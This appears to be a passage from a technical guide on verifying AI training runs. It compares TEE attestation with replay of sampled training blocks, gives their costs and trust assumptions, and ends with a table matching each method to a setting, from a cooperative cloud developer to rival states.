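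Jin and colleagues solve the memory problem by dividing training into blocks that each cover only a few layers of the model for a few steps. The developer stores the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the client. A CPU TEE can then recheck any block without loading the rest of the model, and the client never sees the weights. For models with 8 and 14 billion weights, recording lengthened training by 11 to 36 percent, and rechecking a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. Every 2,048 training examples required 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage. The client should wait until the run ends before checking, because a developer who sees when the TEE is busy could learn something about how the client chooses blocks.

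The developer could also train on old GPUs and recheck the selected steps on a newer, attested server with eight B200s. Nobody appears to have built this setup, but at about 27 seconds per step in confidential-computing mode, rechecking 260 steps would take roughly two hours.

In all these designs, the auditor doesn't have to trust the training GPUs but still has to trust the CPU's attestation key. The designs therefore don't protect against a developer who can physically open the server that does the checking.

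### Choosing attestation, replay or both

It is unclear whether any regulator or technical standard currently accepts an attested training record as proof. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't prescribe attestation or replay as a way to do so. Petrie and Aarne think that records signed in a TEE may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a developer would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack the hardware. A court or regulator may disagree. The developer should ask the regulator to confirm in writing what evidence it will accept, as part of the terms in step 1.

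Petrie and Aarne doubt that such records would withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access. For checks between states, they suggest using the records while more trustworthy hardware is being developed, along with tamper-evident enclosures, extra sensors and intelligence agencies that look for cheating. Their proposed guarantee processor would need about 0.5 percent of a Blackwell GPU's computing power to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 multiprocessors.

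| Case | Method | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative developer in a third-party cloud | Attestation, with replay if a check fails | The developer can't open the server, the cloud company has little reason to cheat, and the auditor doesn't need the records or weights |
| Developer on its own site | Both, with inspectors and seals | The developer could extract a key, and random replay on the auditor's computers would probably expose a largely invented run |
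| Rival states | Replay on computers that both sides trust, with attestation as supporting evidence | A government could put pressure on the chip manufacturer, and neither side can easily rule out a back door |
| Old GPUs without a TEE | Replay of the whole run if it is short, or of a sample if it is long | The GPUs can't attest, and nobody has adapted rechecking from a CPU TEE to unlearning |
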